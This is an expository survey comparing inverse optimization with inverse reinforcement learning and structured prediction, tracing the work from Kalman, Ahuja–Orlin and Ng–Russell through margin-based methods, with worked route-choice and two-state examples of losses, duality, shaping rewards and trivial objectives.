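# Inverse optimization compared with inverse reinforcement learning and structured prediction

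## What it means to infer an objective from decisions

Ordinary optimization takes an objective and constraints and computes the best decision. Inverse optimization takes observed decisions, usually together with the constraints, and computes an objective under which those decisions are optimal or nearly so. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey of the field, describes uses in transport, health care and power systems, where researchers infer unstated preferences from recorded routes, treatments and electricity consumption.

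Asking people for their objectives often fails, because much of what they know is tacit. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production planner who knows from experience that mixing too many product families in one plant causes bottlenecks, but who may never have stated this as a formal rule. Its method estimates such rules together with the planner's perceived costs. In the paper's three case studies, one of which uses the routing data of the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, modelling both the rules and the costs predicted the experts' decisions better.

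Several machine learning problems are closely related to this one. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares a designer from specifying a reward by hand. Structured prediction predicts outputs with internal parts, such as the parse tree of a sentence. In the branch relevant here, described in *Learning Differentiable Surrogate Losses for Structured Prediction* (2024), the learner fits a function that scores input-output pairs, then predicts by searching for the output with the best score. In predict-then-optimize, a model forecasts the costs in an optimization problem, such as travel times on a road network, and a solver picks the decision. Reward models are learned functions that score an AI system's outputs; developers use them to train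 the system or to select among its answers.

### The forward problem and a choice of three routes

All of these methods rest on an assumption about how decisions and objectives are connected. In inverse optimization that assumption is the *forward problem*, the optimization problem that the analyst supposes the observed decision maker (the *demonstrator*) to be solving. It has a *feasible set* X, which contains every decision open to the demonstrator, and an objective, which gives each decision a cost. In the simplest case the cost is a weighted sum. A vector x describes the decision, an *objective vector* θ holds the weights, and the demonstrator solves

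minimize θᵀx over x in X(u),

where θᵀx stands for θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … and u is the *context*, meaning whatever the analyst can see changing from one occasion to the next, such as the weather or the roads that are open. The *inverse problem* is to find a θ under which the observed x is optimal or nearly optimal.

A traveller can get to work by three routes. Route A takes 30 minutes and costs nothing, route B takes 20 minutes and costs 4 dollars, and route C takes 28 minutes and costs 3 dollars. The traveller minimizes θ₁ times minutes plus θ₂ times dollars, where neither weight is negative. An analyst knows the routes but not the weights, and sees the traveller take B.

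B is optimal when its objective value is no greater than A's or C's. The comparison with A requires 20θ₁ + 4θ₂ ≤ 30θ₁, which simplifies to θ₂ ≤ 2.5θ₁. The comparison with C requires only θ₂ ≤ 8θ₁, which the first condition already guarantees, so the first condition alone determines whether B is optimal. B saves ten minutes compared with A for four dollars, so someone who chooses it values an hour at 24 dollars or more.

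The weights that pass this test form a *cone*, meaning that if θ belongs to the set, so does every positive multiple of it. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) lead to the same choice on any set of routes, so observed choices cannot distinguish them. For this reason, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, consider only objective vectors of length one.

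More trips on the same routes would not narrow the cone if the traveller kept taking B, but a change of context might. Suppose the toll on B rises to 5 dollars and the traveller still takes it. Then θ₂ is at most 2θ₁. If the toll then rises to 6 dollars and the traveller switches to A, θ₂ is at least 1.67θ₁, and the analyst now knows the exchange rate between dollars and minutes fairly well.

Route C's weighted sum is no higher than A's only if θ₂ ≤ 0.67θ₁, and no higher than B's only if θ₂ ≥ 8θ₁. No nonzero, nonnegative pair of weights satisfies both, even though C is faster than A and cheaper than B. This is because a traveller who took A one day in four and B on the other days would average 22.5 minutes and 3 dollars, which is C's price and 5.5 minutes less. With nonnegative weights, C's weighted sum can't be lower than this mixture's, so it can't be lower than both A's and B's.

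### Duality, and decisions made in sequence

With three routes the analyst can check every alternative. With millions of feasible decisions this is hopeless, and the standard way round it comes from linear programming. A *linear program* has a linear objective and linear constraints: minimize θᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b. Each one has a partner, its *dual*, with one variable per constraint of the original:

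maximize bᵀλ subject to Aᵀλ = θ and λ ≥ 0.

For any feasible x and λ, θᵀx − bᵀλ = λᵀ(Ax − b) ≥ 0, so bᵀλ is a lower bound on θᵀx. When the two values are equal, x and λ are both optimal. The condition λᵀ(Ax − b) = 0 is called *complementary slackness*. It means that a dual variable can be positive only if x satisfies the corresponding constraint with equality.

So a suitable λ is enough to show that x is optimal, without listing the alternatives. Once the analyst has observed x, the conditions are linear in the unknowns θ and λ. In the route example, suppose the traveller splits trips among the routes in shares that sum to one. The dual then has one variable, v, which cannot exceed the cost of any route, and complementary slackness requires v to equal the cost of each route in use. If the traveller uses B, then v = 20θ₁ + 4θ₂, and the two remaining constraints are the inequalities already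 derived.

Many decisions come in sequence, each one altering the options for the next. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states s, actions a, probabilities p(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a *reward* r(s, a), and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. The highest total discounted reward obtainable from each state, v(s), satisfies the Bellman equation,

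v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and a policy is optimal if its action attains this maximum in every state. The traveller would face such a problem by choosing a road at each junction as traffic changed, with reward equal to minus the cost.

When there are finitely many states and actions, this too is a linear program. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu use complementary slackness to describe all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal, just as for routes. The dual variables are the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. For this reason, Dong (2026) classifies inverse reinforcement learning as a form of inverse optimization in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The classification is fair for small problems, but in large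 ones the transition probabilities may be unknown and the policy only partly visible, and the linear program is then of little direct use.

### What the analyst gets to see

The methods differ most plainly in their data.

| Method | What the analyst observes | What the analyst estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse optimization | Decisions, with the feasible set for each | An objective vector |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A whole policy, or trajectories (sequences of states and actions) | A reward function |
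| Structured prediction | Inputs with their correct outputs | A scoring function |
| Predict-then-optimize | Contexts with past objective vectors | A rule that predicts the objective vector from the context |
| Reward models | Comparisons between outputs | A function that scores outputs |

Past objective vectors are the most informative of these. A navigation company can look up how long each road took last Tuesday, and Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, assume records of this kind. They note that inverse optimization typically has one unknown objective and no past samples of it. Sun, Liu and Li (2023), in *Maximum Optimality Margin*, explain that an optimal decision only places the objective vector somewhere inside a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. For the traveller on route B, that region is the cone θ₂ ≤ 2.5θ₁, whereas a record of the weights would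 give their exact values.

A comparison between two options gives less information about the objective than a choice from a larger set. "B is better than A" yields one inequality, choosing B from three routes yields two, and choosing from a large feasible set yields many. In inverse reinforcement learning, a full policy gives more information than a set of trajectories because it includes what the demonstrator would do in states that never came up. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated both cases in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and called the case with a finite set of trajectories more realistic.

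In structured prediction, an output such as a sentence's parse tree is not anyone's choice, and the scoring function need not represent anyone's preferences. It only has to rank the correct output highest, so two quite different scoring functions that predict equally well are equally good. An analyst who wants to know what a traveller's time is worth needs more than accurate predictions, because two such functions could imply different values.

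### Measuring how badly an objective fits

Suppose the analyst records 100 trips, all with the same three routes at the original times and prices. The traveller takes B on 80 of them, A on 10 and C on 10. The trips on B are optimal only if θ₂ ≤ 2.5θ₁, those on A only if θ₂ ≥ 2.5θ₁, and those on C only if both weights are zero. So the only objective that makes all 100 trips optimal is (0, 0), under which every route is equally good. Without the trips on C, the weights can be nonzero but must lie on the line θ₂ = 2.5θ₁, where the traveller is indifferent between A and B, even though B is eight times as common in the data.

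An exact fit is therefore no use here. The analyst instead needs a *loss function*, which measures how badly an objective fits one observation, and minimizes its average over the data. Three loss functions recur in this literature. We can compare them using one of the trips on C, supposing that the analyst's current estimate is θ = (1, 1) and the true objective is θ* = (1, 3). A, B and C cost 30, 24 and 31 under the estimate, and 30, 32 and 37 under the true objective.

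The *suboptimality loss* is how much worse the observed decision y is than the best one, measured by the estimated objective:

θᵀy − min { θᵀx : x in X } = 31 − 24 = 7.

The *decision loss* is the distance between the observed decision and the one that the estimated objective would produce, or the nearest such decision if there are several. The estimate (1, 1) produces B, so the loss is the distance from (28, 3) to (20, 4), which is √65, or about 8.1. The loss depends on the units, and would be about 100 if prices were in cents.

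*Regret* is how much worse the decision induced by the estimate is than the best one, measured by the true objective. The estimate leads to B, at a true cost of 32, while A would have cost 30, so the regret is 2. Calculating regret requires the true objective but not the observed trip on C, so only someone who has past objective vectors can use it as a training loss.

Papers use different names for these losses. Sun and colleagues call regret the "estimate loss", and Elmachtoub and Grigas call it the SPO loss, after their paper's title. In work on games, *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) calls a squared form of the decision loss the "predictability loss".

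The choice of loss depends partly on computing time. If θ₁ is fixed at 1 and θ₂ rises past 2.5, the predicted route switches from B to A. For a trip on C, the decision loss then drops at once from 8.1 to 3.6, while the suboptimality loss passes through 5.5 without a jump. Regret also jumps. Methods that improve an estimate by small steps fail when the loss jumps like this. Holani and colleagues, whose forward problems include yes-or-no decisions, start with the decision loss as the natural choice but switch to the suboptimality loss because the computation becomes prohibitive as observations accumulate.

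### Noise, consistency and trivial objectives

Besides ease of computation, the methods differ in three other ways, one of which is how they handle noise. Observed decisions may be suboptimal because of measurement error or the demonstrator's imperfect reasoning (*Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, 2026). Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi separate noise in the decision, which disturbs an optimal choice after it is made, from noise in the objective, which shifts the weights before the demonstrator optimizes. Noise in the objective could explain the trips on A, since a dollar may matter more on some mornings. It can't explain the trips on C, because no shift between nonnegative weights makes C optimal, so either the record is wrong or the traveller made a mistake. The two assumptions about noise can lead to different estimates from the same trips.

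Another is *consistency*, which means that the estimate reaches its target as data grow without limit. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu distinguish risk consistency, where the loss approaches the lowest value that any allowed objective could achieve, from parameter consistency, where the estimate approaches the true θ. Parameter consistency needs data that distinguish one θ from another, which a million trips on B at an unchanged toll would not provide. Elmachtoub and Grigas use a third notion. They replace regret with a *surrogate loss*, which is easier to minimize, and ask whether minimizing it with full knowledge of the data's distribution would also minimize regret.

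Another danger is a *trivial objective*, one that makes every feasible decision equally good. The estimate (0, 0) has a suboptimality loss of zero on all 100 trips, a failure that Sun and colleagues say earlier papers overlooked. Its decision loss is also zero, because the observed route is always among the optimal ones. Its regret depends on how the analyst breaks ties. Regret is zero if the traveller takes the truly best route and 37 − 30 = 7 if the traveller takes the worst. Because of this dependence, Elmachtoub and Grigas assume the worst. For routes, requiring the weights to add up to one is enough to exclude (0, 0). The same step does less for sequential decisions, because a shaping reward built from a function of the state can be far from zero everywhere and still give every policy the same return from a given start.

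## Exact inverse problems, 1964 to 2001

The first inverse problems assumed noise-free data. Given the constraints and either one decision or one complete policy, the analyst looked for an objective that made the behaviour exactly optimal. Researchers in control theory, geophysics, operations research and artificial intelligence each posed a version of this problem between 1964 and 2001. Often too many objectives fitted, including some that would have fitted any behaviour.

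### Four versions of one question

Rudolf Kalman, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), asked whether a given feedback rule minimizes some quadratic cost, and if so which one. In the simplest case a controller tries to hold one quantity x at zero. Left alone, x changes at rate fx, and the controller adds a correction u. An engineer observes the rule u = −kx and supposes that it minimizes the total over time of qx² + u², where q is the unknown price of deviation relative to effort. Solving the forward problem for the best k and rearranging gives

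q = k(k − 2f).

If f = 1, deviations grow unless the controller acts, and any k above 1 brings x back to zero. But q is positive only when k exceeds 2, so no positive q makes a rule with k = 1.5 optimal, even though that rule brings x back to zero. A rule with k = 3 is optimal for exactly one value of q, which is 3.

Geophysicists met the problem when they tried to work out what the ground is made of from the arrival times of earthquake waves. They model a region as a network of square cells, in which each arc joins two neighbouring cells and its weight is the time a wave takes to pass between them. Nobody knows these times accurately, but waves take the quickest path, so observed arrivals help to estimate them. Burton and Toint, in *On an Instance of the Inverse Shortest Paths Problem* (1992), looked for the arc weights closest to a prior estimate under which the observed paths are shortest.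 The method assumes only that something is minimized, so it applies even when the demonstrator, here a wave, has no preferences.

In *Inverse Optimization*, Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin (2001) credit Burton and Toint's work with starting the interest in such problems among specialists in mathematical programming. That interest spread quickly, and a table in Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization, Part I* (1998) lists ten kinds of inverse problem that researchers had already studied, including inverse versions of spanning trees, minimum cuts and sorting. The 2001 paper gave one theory that covered many of these problems.

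In artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell posed the sequential version of the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng gave algorithms for it two years later. They wanted to recover the reward because they thought it was more useful than the behaviour. Their paper calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so whether a recovered reward meets that description depends on which one the method returns.

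### The smallest change to a prior cost

Ahuja and Orlin start from a prior cost vector c and a feasible decision x⁰, which may or may not be optimal under c. They look for the cost vector d that

minimizes Σ wⱼ|dⱼ − cⱼ| subject to x⁰ being optimal under d,

where the weight wⱼ is large for costs that the analyst trusts. They also treat a version that minimizes the largest weighted change instead of the sum. When the forward problem is a linear program, complementary slackness requires d to be a combination, with nonnegative multipliers, of the coefficient vectors of those constraints that x⁰ satisfies with equality. Splitting each change into an increase and a decrease removes the absolute values, so the inverse problem is a linear program too.

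Ahuja and Orlin extend this beyond linear programs. If an algorithm solves the forward problem in polynomial time for any linear cost, then under mild conditions the inverse problem can also be solved in polynomial time. A forward solver can test any trial cost vector. Either x⁰ is optimal under it, or the solver returns a better decision, and comparing that decision with x⁰ gives an inequality that the trial vector violates. The proof uses ideas from the ellipsoid algorithm, which is slow in practice, so the result does not provide a practical method.

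The route example shows what a prior does. Suppose the analyst begins with weights (1, 4) on minutes and dollars, which value an hour at 15 dollars. Routes A, B and C then have weighted totals of 30, 36 and 40, but the traveller takes B. B is optimal only if θ₂ ≤ 2.5θ₁. The analyst could lower the weight on dollars by 1.5 or raise the weight on minutes by 0.6, and would make the smaller change if both initial weights were trusted equally. The new weights are (1.6, 4), which give A and B the same total of 48. They value an hour at 24 dollars, the lowest value consistent with the trip.

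Such ties are typical. If the prior cost vector does not already make the observed decision optimal, the nearest vector that does is on the boundary of the set of fitting vectors, where the observed decision is tied with another. Ahuja and Orlin's method for shortest paths also produces a tie. With equal weights on all arcs, the method solves the ordinary shortest-path problem under the prior costs, then lowers the cost of each arc that is on the observed path but not on the shortest one. It lowers each by the arc's *reduced cost*, which is how much more it costs to use that arc and then continue optimally than to take the best route from the same node. All other costs stay the same, and the observed path becomes one of at least two shortest paths.

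A prior also gives some protection against trivial objectives, because the zero vector is usually far from it. But the method still returns the zero vector when no other objective fits the observed choice. For a trip on route C, for example, it returns (0, 0) whatever the prior.

Requiring exact optimality makes more sense when the decision is a target than when it is an observation. In Ahuja and Orlin's example, a planner knows the traffic pattern that would minimize total travel time, but drivers produce a different one because each chooses the best route for themselves. Tolls change the drivers' costs, and finding the smallest set of tolls that makes the planner's pattern optimal for them is an inverse problem. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu distinguish such design problems from estimation problems, where the analyst wants to learn what someone already values. In design, the analyst chooses x⁰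 and the prior is the true current cost. In estimation, the prior may be little more than a guess, and if the data leave a wide cone of possibilities, that guess largely determines the answer.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell had no prior reward to stay close to. They assumed that the analyst knows the demonstrator's whole policy π and all the transition probabilities, and that the reward r(s) depends only on the state. The value v(s) of following π from each state then satisfies v = r + γPv, where γ is the discount factor and P is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, which is linear in r. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the expected next value under the demonstrated action is at least as high as under any other action. These conditions are linear in v, and therefore in r.

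Many rewards satisfy them, so Ng and Russell added two preferences. As Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the program, it is to

maximize Σₛ min over a ≠ π(s) of { E[v(s′) | s, π(s)] − E[v(s′) | s, a] } − κ Σₛ |r(s)|,

subject to every difference in braces being nonnegative and to |r(s)| ≤ R. The first sum is a *margin*: it favours rewards under which the demonstrated action clearly beats the next best one, an idea that later methods developed much further. The penalty, with weight κ, favours rewards that are zero in most states. The bound R is necessary because doubling a reward doubles its margin, so without a bound the objective could grow forever.

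The rest of this section uses a decision process with states 1 and 2, two actions, and γ = 0.9. "Stay" keeps the demonstrator in the same state and "move" takes it to the other. Suppose the demonstrator stays in state 1 and moves there from state 2. Then v(1) = 10r(1) and v(2) = r(2) + 9r(1), so the policy is optimal whenever r(1) ≥ r(2). The margin is r(1) − r(2) in each state, and the program maximizes 2(r(1) − r(2)) − κ(|r(1)| + |r(2)|). The solution is (R, −R), as large as the bound allows, when κ < 2, and (0, 0) when κ > 2.

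Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. Above it, the penalty brings back the trivial reward that the margin was meant to avoid. They recommend searching for a penalty just below the threshold, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. In the example, the behaviour establishes only that state 1 is at least as good as state 2, and everything else in (R, −R) comes from the analyst's preferences.

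These preferences can still be useful in larger problems. Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16 × 16 grid where each action had a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random one. The program took 1.65 seconds and recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would mean proportional). The optimal policy for the recovered reward chose the true action in 94 percent of states. Since the constraints force the demonstrated policy to be optimal, the two actions in each remaining state must be tied under the recovered reward, apart from any numerical error.

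Some policies have no useful explanation of this kind. Suppose the demonstrator stays put in both states. This is optimal in state 1 only if r(1) ≥ r(2), and in state 2 only if r(2) ≥ r(1), so the rewards must be equal and every policy is optimal. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) characterizes when some reward makes a policy strictly better than its alternatives and when the policy can at most tie with them. The paper also describes a case in which only the zero reward makes the policy optimal, but this can't occur, because any constant reward does too.

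Ties matter more when the analyst estimates the transition probabilities from data, because a small error can break a tie. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no finite sample is enough for policies that can at best tie for optimal. For policies that can be strictly optimal, they give a variant of the program whose data requirement grows roughly as n² log(nk)/β², where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and β is the margin that a reward of fixed total size can achieve.

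Imperfect demonstrators are harder still. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell called suboptimal behaviour an important open problem. Zhu and colleagues consider a demonstrator that alternates between conflicting goals, such as a snake in a video game that chases one piece of food after another. No single reward for position explains its whole path, so the program is likely to return zero. They split the record wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each segment. In their test, they supplied the times of the changes, which an analyst would normally have to estimate.

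### Inverse reinforcement learning as inverse linear programming

Ng and Russell wrote their conditions in terms of value functions. Using occupancy measures as the decision variables turns their problem into an inverse linear program of the kind Ahuja and Orlin studied. This change also makes it easy to allow rewards that depend on the action as well as the state.

Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and let d be a policy's occupancy measure, which counts its discounted visits to each state-action pair. The policy's expected return is then Σ r(s, a)d(s, a), which is linear in d. The forward problem is to

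maximize Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)
subject to Σₐ d(s, a) − γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) = μ(s) for every state s, and d ≥ 0,

where the second sum in the constraint runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The constraint is simple bookkeeping: visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The occupancy measures that satisfy it form a polytope (a bounded polyhedron), as Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe.

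The dual has one variable V(s) for each state:

minimize Σ μ(s)V(s)
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for every s and a,

where the expectation is over the next state s′ after action a in state s. Let λ(s, a) ≥ 0 be the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Complementary slackness requires λ(s, a) to be zero wherever the demonstrator's occupancy is positive. Rearranging gives every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal:

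r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − λ(s, a),

with λ nonnegative everywhere and zero wherever the demonstrator acts. The function V can be anything at all.

To check this, multiply both sides by the occupancy measure d of any policy and add up. The bookkeeping constraint turns the terms in V into Σ μ(s)V(s), so

return of the policy = Σ μ(s)V(s) − Σ λ(s, a)d(s, a).

The demonstrator never takes an action with positive λ, so its expected reward is Σ μ(s)V(s). No policy has a higher expected reward, and any shortfall, Σ λ(s, a)d(s, a), is the policy's suboptimality loss. Differences in reward between policies therefore depend only on λ, because V contributes the same amount to every policy.

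*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for continuous states and actions. This version covers demonstrators whose actions are random or depend on past events, because it uses only the demonstrator's occupancy measure and doesn't need a rule that assigns one action to each state.

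### Rewards under which every policy is optimal

If λ is zero everywhere, the reward is r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] and every policy returns Σ μ(s)V(s). Along any sequence of states the terms cancel, because each step subtracts γV(s′) and the next step adds it back, leaving only V at the starting state. This is a shaping reward, which is meant to give a learning system hints about its progress without changing what it should learn to do. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to a reward, for any function φ of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Taking φ = −V gives the reward above.

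Let V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 0 in the two-state process.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 | 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10 |
| 2 | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 |

Under this reward, every policy has the same return from a given starting state, even though leaving state 1 gives ten times the reward of staying there and going back carries a large penalty. From state 1, staying forever returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving once and then staying in state 2 returns 10 + 0 = 10. Moving back and forth forever returns 10 − 8.1 + 8.1 − 6.56 + 6.56 − …, which also converges to 10. From state 2, every policy returns 0.

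The formula also shows that there are no other trivial rewards, provided that the demonstrator could reach every state. A policy that gives every action some probability then has positive occupancy everywhere. If it is optimal, its shortfall is zero, so λ must be zero for every pair. The trivial rewards are therefore the zero reward (V = 0), constant rewards (V the same in every state) and shaping rewards that vary, like the one in the table. They form a space with one dimension per state. In this example, that space is a plane in the four-dimensional space of possible rewards, and the zero reward is one point on it.

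### What normalization excludes

In the electronic companion to their survey, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu call degenerate estimates a weakness shared by inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning. For inverse reinforcement learning, they mention the all-zero reward and the invariance that Ng, Harada and Russell proved. They write that inverse optimization has a similar but lesser problem with ambiguity of scale, which a normalization constraint often removes easily.

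The remark is right only about scale. Normalization does much less to rule out trivial objectives. Dividing the rewards in the table by their length, √182 or about 13.5, gives 0.07 and 0.74 in state 1 and 0 and −0.67 in state 2. These rewards have length one, and every policy from state 1 returns 0.74. Requiring length one excludes the all-zero reward but leaves a circle of trivial rewards on the plane.

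Other normalizations can fail in the same way. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) estimate a set of rewards instead of a single one, and require each reward's values to be nonnegative and add up to one. They point out that the uniform reward still meets this requirement. Less obvious rewards can meet it too. For example, V = (10, 9.5) gives rewards of 1 and 1.45 in state 1 and 0.95 and 0.5 in state 2. These are all positive, and dividing them by their sum, 3.9, makes them add up to one.

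Nor is the problem special to sequential decisions. Take any linear program that minimizes θᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. Choose a vector p with one entry per constraint and set θ = Aᵀp, which is to say, pick any cost in the row space of A. Then

θᵀx = pᵀAx = pᵀb

for every feasible x, so all feasible decisions cost the same. The shaping rewards are an instance of this, with the bookkeeping constraints as the rows of A and V as p.

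In shortest-path problems, A has one row per node, and a cost in its row space is a difference of *node potentials*, so the arc from i to j costs pᵢ − pⱼ. Suppose the potentials are 10 at home, 4 at a northern junction, 7 at a southern junction and 0 at the office. The roads through the north then cost 6 and 4, and those through the south cost 3 and 7. These look like ordinary travel times, but both routes cost 10, as would any other path from home to the office with arc costs set in this way. An analyst who fitted these costs to a driver's trips would get a perfect fit but learn nothing from it. Inverse optimization thus has the same weakness as inverse reinforcement learning whenever its forward problem has equality constraints and the analyst lets every cost vary freely.

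Normalization was enough to exclude trivial objectives in the route example because the costs could not vary freely. The three shares must add up to one, so a trivial objective gives all three routes the same cost. But each route's cost has to be θ₁ times its minutes plus θ₂ times its dollars, and A, B and C cost the same only when both weights are zero. In general, normalization is enough when zero is the only trivial objective that the analyst's model allows.

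Ng and Russell's restriction to rewards that depend only on the state works similarly. A shaping reward has this form only if E[V(s′)] is the same for every action available in a state. In the two-state process, that forces V(1) = V(2), which leaves only constant shaping rewards. But the restriction also rules out some good explanations. A reward of 0 for staying and −1 for moving explains the demonstrator that stays put in both states, although no useful state reward does. Kalman's problem also benefits from a restriction, because the counterpart of a shaping reward there contains the product xu, and his cost, qx² + u², has no such term.

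A more direct remedy, which would also work for rewards, is to exclude the row space. Elsewhere in their companion, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu describe a model that measures how closely cancer patients' paths through the health system follow recommended ones. The model requires the cost vector θ to have norm one and to satisfy Aθ = 0. If θ were a difference of node potentials, so that θ = Aᵀp, then θᵀθ = pᵀAθ = 0, so θ would be zero and could not have norm one. Adding the condition Aθ = 0 does not worsen the fit, because the analyst can subtract the row-space part of any cost vector without changing which paths are shortest.

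Kamoutsi and colleagues instead normalize the part of the objective that affects decisions. In a finite problem, their constraint amounts to requiring the λ(s, a) to sum to one. They prove that it excludes constant rewards. When every state is reachable, it excludes all shaping rewards, since these have λ = 0. The constraint still allows a shaping reward to be added to a useful reward, because this changes V but not λ.

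Adding the shaping reward does not affect predictions of the same demonstrator in the same surroundings, but it can matter if the surroundings change. Suppose the demonstrator starts in state 1 and always stays there. One reward that explains this gives −2 for moving out of state 1 and 0 for everything else. Adding the shaping reward from the table gives 1 for staying in state 1, 8 for moving out of it, 0 for staying in state 2 and −9 for moving back. Both rewards rank all policies identically. Now suppose that the way out of state 1 jams, so that trying to move leaves the demonstrator in state 1, and that the analyst keeps the same reward for each action in each state. With the simpler reward, trying to move forever returns −20 and staying returns 0. With the shaped reward, trying to move forever returns 80 and staying returns 10, so the best policy is to keep trying to move even though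 the way out is jammed. A reward recovered from behaviour may therefore not be the transferable description of a task that Ng and Russell hoped for, even when it fits the behaviour exactly and is not trivial.

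## Margins and feature matching, 2003 to 2008

Machine learning researchers encountered the trivial objective in prediction problems. Given inputs paired with correct outputs, they wanted a scoring function that ranked the correct output first, but a function that scores every output equally also ranks it first, in a tie. From 2003, they required the correct output to outscore every other output by a set amount, the margin. Ng and Russell's linear program had rewarded large margins without requiring them, and it still returned a zero reward when its penalty was too high.

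### Requiring a win

Taskar, Guestrin and Koller (2003), in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, studied tasks such as reading handwritten words, where the output is a whole string of letters. An eight-letter word has 26⁸ possible readings, or about 209 billion. Their model scores a reading by how well each letter fits its image and how well neighbouring letters go together. If we treat a cost as minus a score, training requires

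θᵀx ≥ θᵀy + Δ(y, x) for every possible output x,

where y is the correct output and Δ(y, x) is the number of letters that x gets wrong. A reading with five wrong letters must therefore lose by five times as much as a reading with one. Among the vectors θ that meet this condition, the method picks the shortest.

The zero vector fails the margin constraint because it would need 0 ≥ 1. Every other trivial objective fails for the same reason, including the shaping rewards that normalization allows. A shaping reward could still be added to a useful objective. Choosing the shortest vector discourages this, and in a fixed network whose costs vary freely, the shortest vector contains no shaping reward.

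An eight-letter word has about 209 billion possible readings, too many to list a condition for each. Taskar and colleagues found that the dual variables of the training problem behave like a probability distribution over readings, and that the problem depends only on the probabilities of single letters and neighbouring pairs. An eight-letter word therefore needs only 7 × 26² = 4,732 pair probabilities. This simplification is exact for chains and trees and approximate for networks with loops.

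Taskar and colleagues tested the method on about 6,100 handwritten words from 150 people, training on about 600 words at a time and testing on the rest. Its error rate was 45 percent lower than that of conditional random fields, a probabilistic model of sequences. Much of that gain came from kernels, which let the margin method use far more features than the probabilistic model could handle. With simple linear features, the error rate was 16 percent lower. A comparison on web pages from four computer science departments was cleaner because both kinds of training used the same features. There, they report 40 percent fewer errors with margin training than with probabilistic training.

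### The structured hinge loss

Noisy data rarely allow every condition to hold, so the method permits violations and charges for them. The smallest allowance that satisfies all the conditions for one observation y is

H(θ) = max over x of { Δ(y, x) + θᵀy − θᵀx } = θᵀy − min over x of { θᵀx − Δ(y, x) }.

This is the *structured hinge loss*, which reduces to the suboptimality loss when Δ is zero. Training minimizes the average of H plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which keeps the norm of θ small.

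The hinge loss is always at least as large as the prediction error it replaces. If x̂ is the output with the lowest cost, then θᵀx̂ ≤ θᵀy, so H(θ) ≥ Δ(y, x̂) + θᵀy − θᵀx̂ ≥ Δ(y, x̂). A low hinge loss on the training data therefore guarantees a low training error. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, prove this for any error measure Δ, which made the approach usable for parse trees, sequence alignments and other outputs. They call this family of methods structured support vector machines.

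They also point out a weakness in computing the loss by subtracting the correct output's lead from Δ. Suppose a wrong output has Δ = 10 and already scores 5 below the correct one. It is unlikely to be chosen, but it still adds a loss of 10 − 5 = 5 and may dominate the training. Their alternative loss is Δ times the amount by which the lead falls short of 1, which is zero here. This loss makes the search harder. When Δ is a sum over the parts of an output, as a count of wrong letters is, the subtracting version needs only the ordinary forward solver with adjusted costs.

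Tsochantaridis and colleagues train without listing every output. Their algorithm starts with no conditions and searches, for each example, for the output that violates its condition most. If the violation exceeds the current allowance by more than a tolerance ε, the algorithm adds that condition and solves the training problem again. It stops when no such output remains. For the hinge loss above, it adds at most the larger of 2nD/ε and 8CDR²/ε² conditions, where n is the number of examples, D the largest possible Δ, R the largest difference between feature vectors and C the weight on violations. The number of possible outputs does not appear in the bound. Ahuja and Orlin's proof of polynomial-time solvability also relied on a solver that returns a violated inequality, but without a margin.

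Operations research took up margins later. Daumé, Khuller and colleagues (2015) observed in *On Correcting Inputs* that most earlier work on inverse optimization did not allow for margins. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) derived an augmented suboptimality loss from the geometry of the fitting cone. This loss coincides with the structured support vector machine in special cases.

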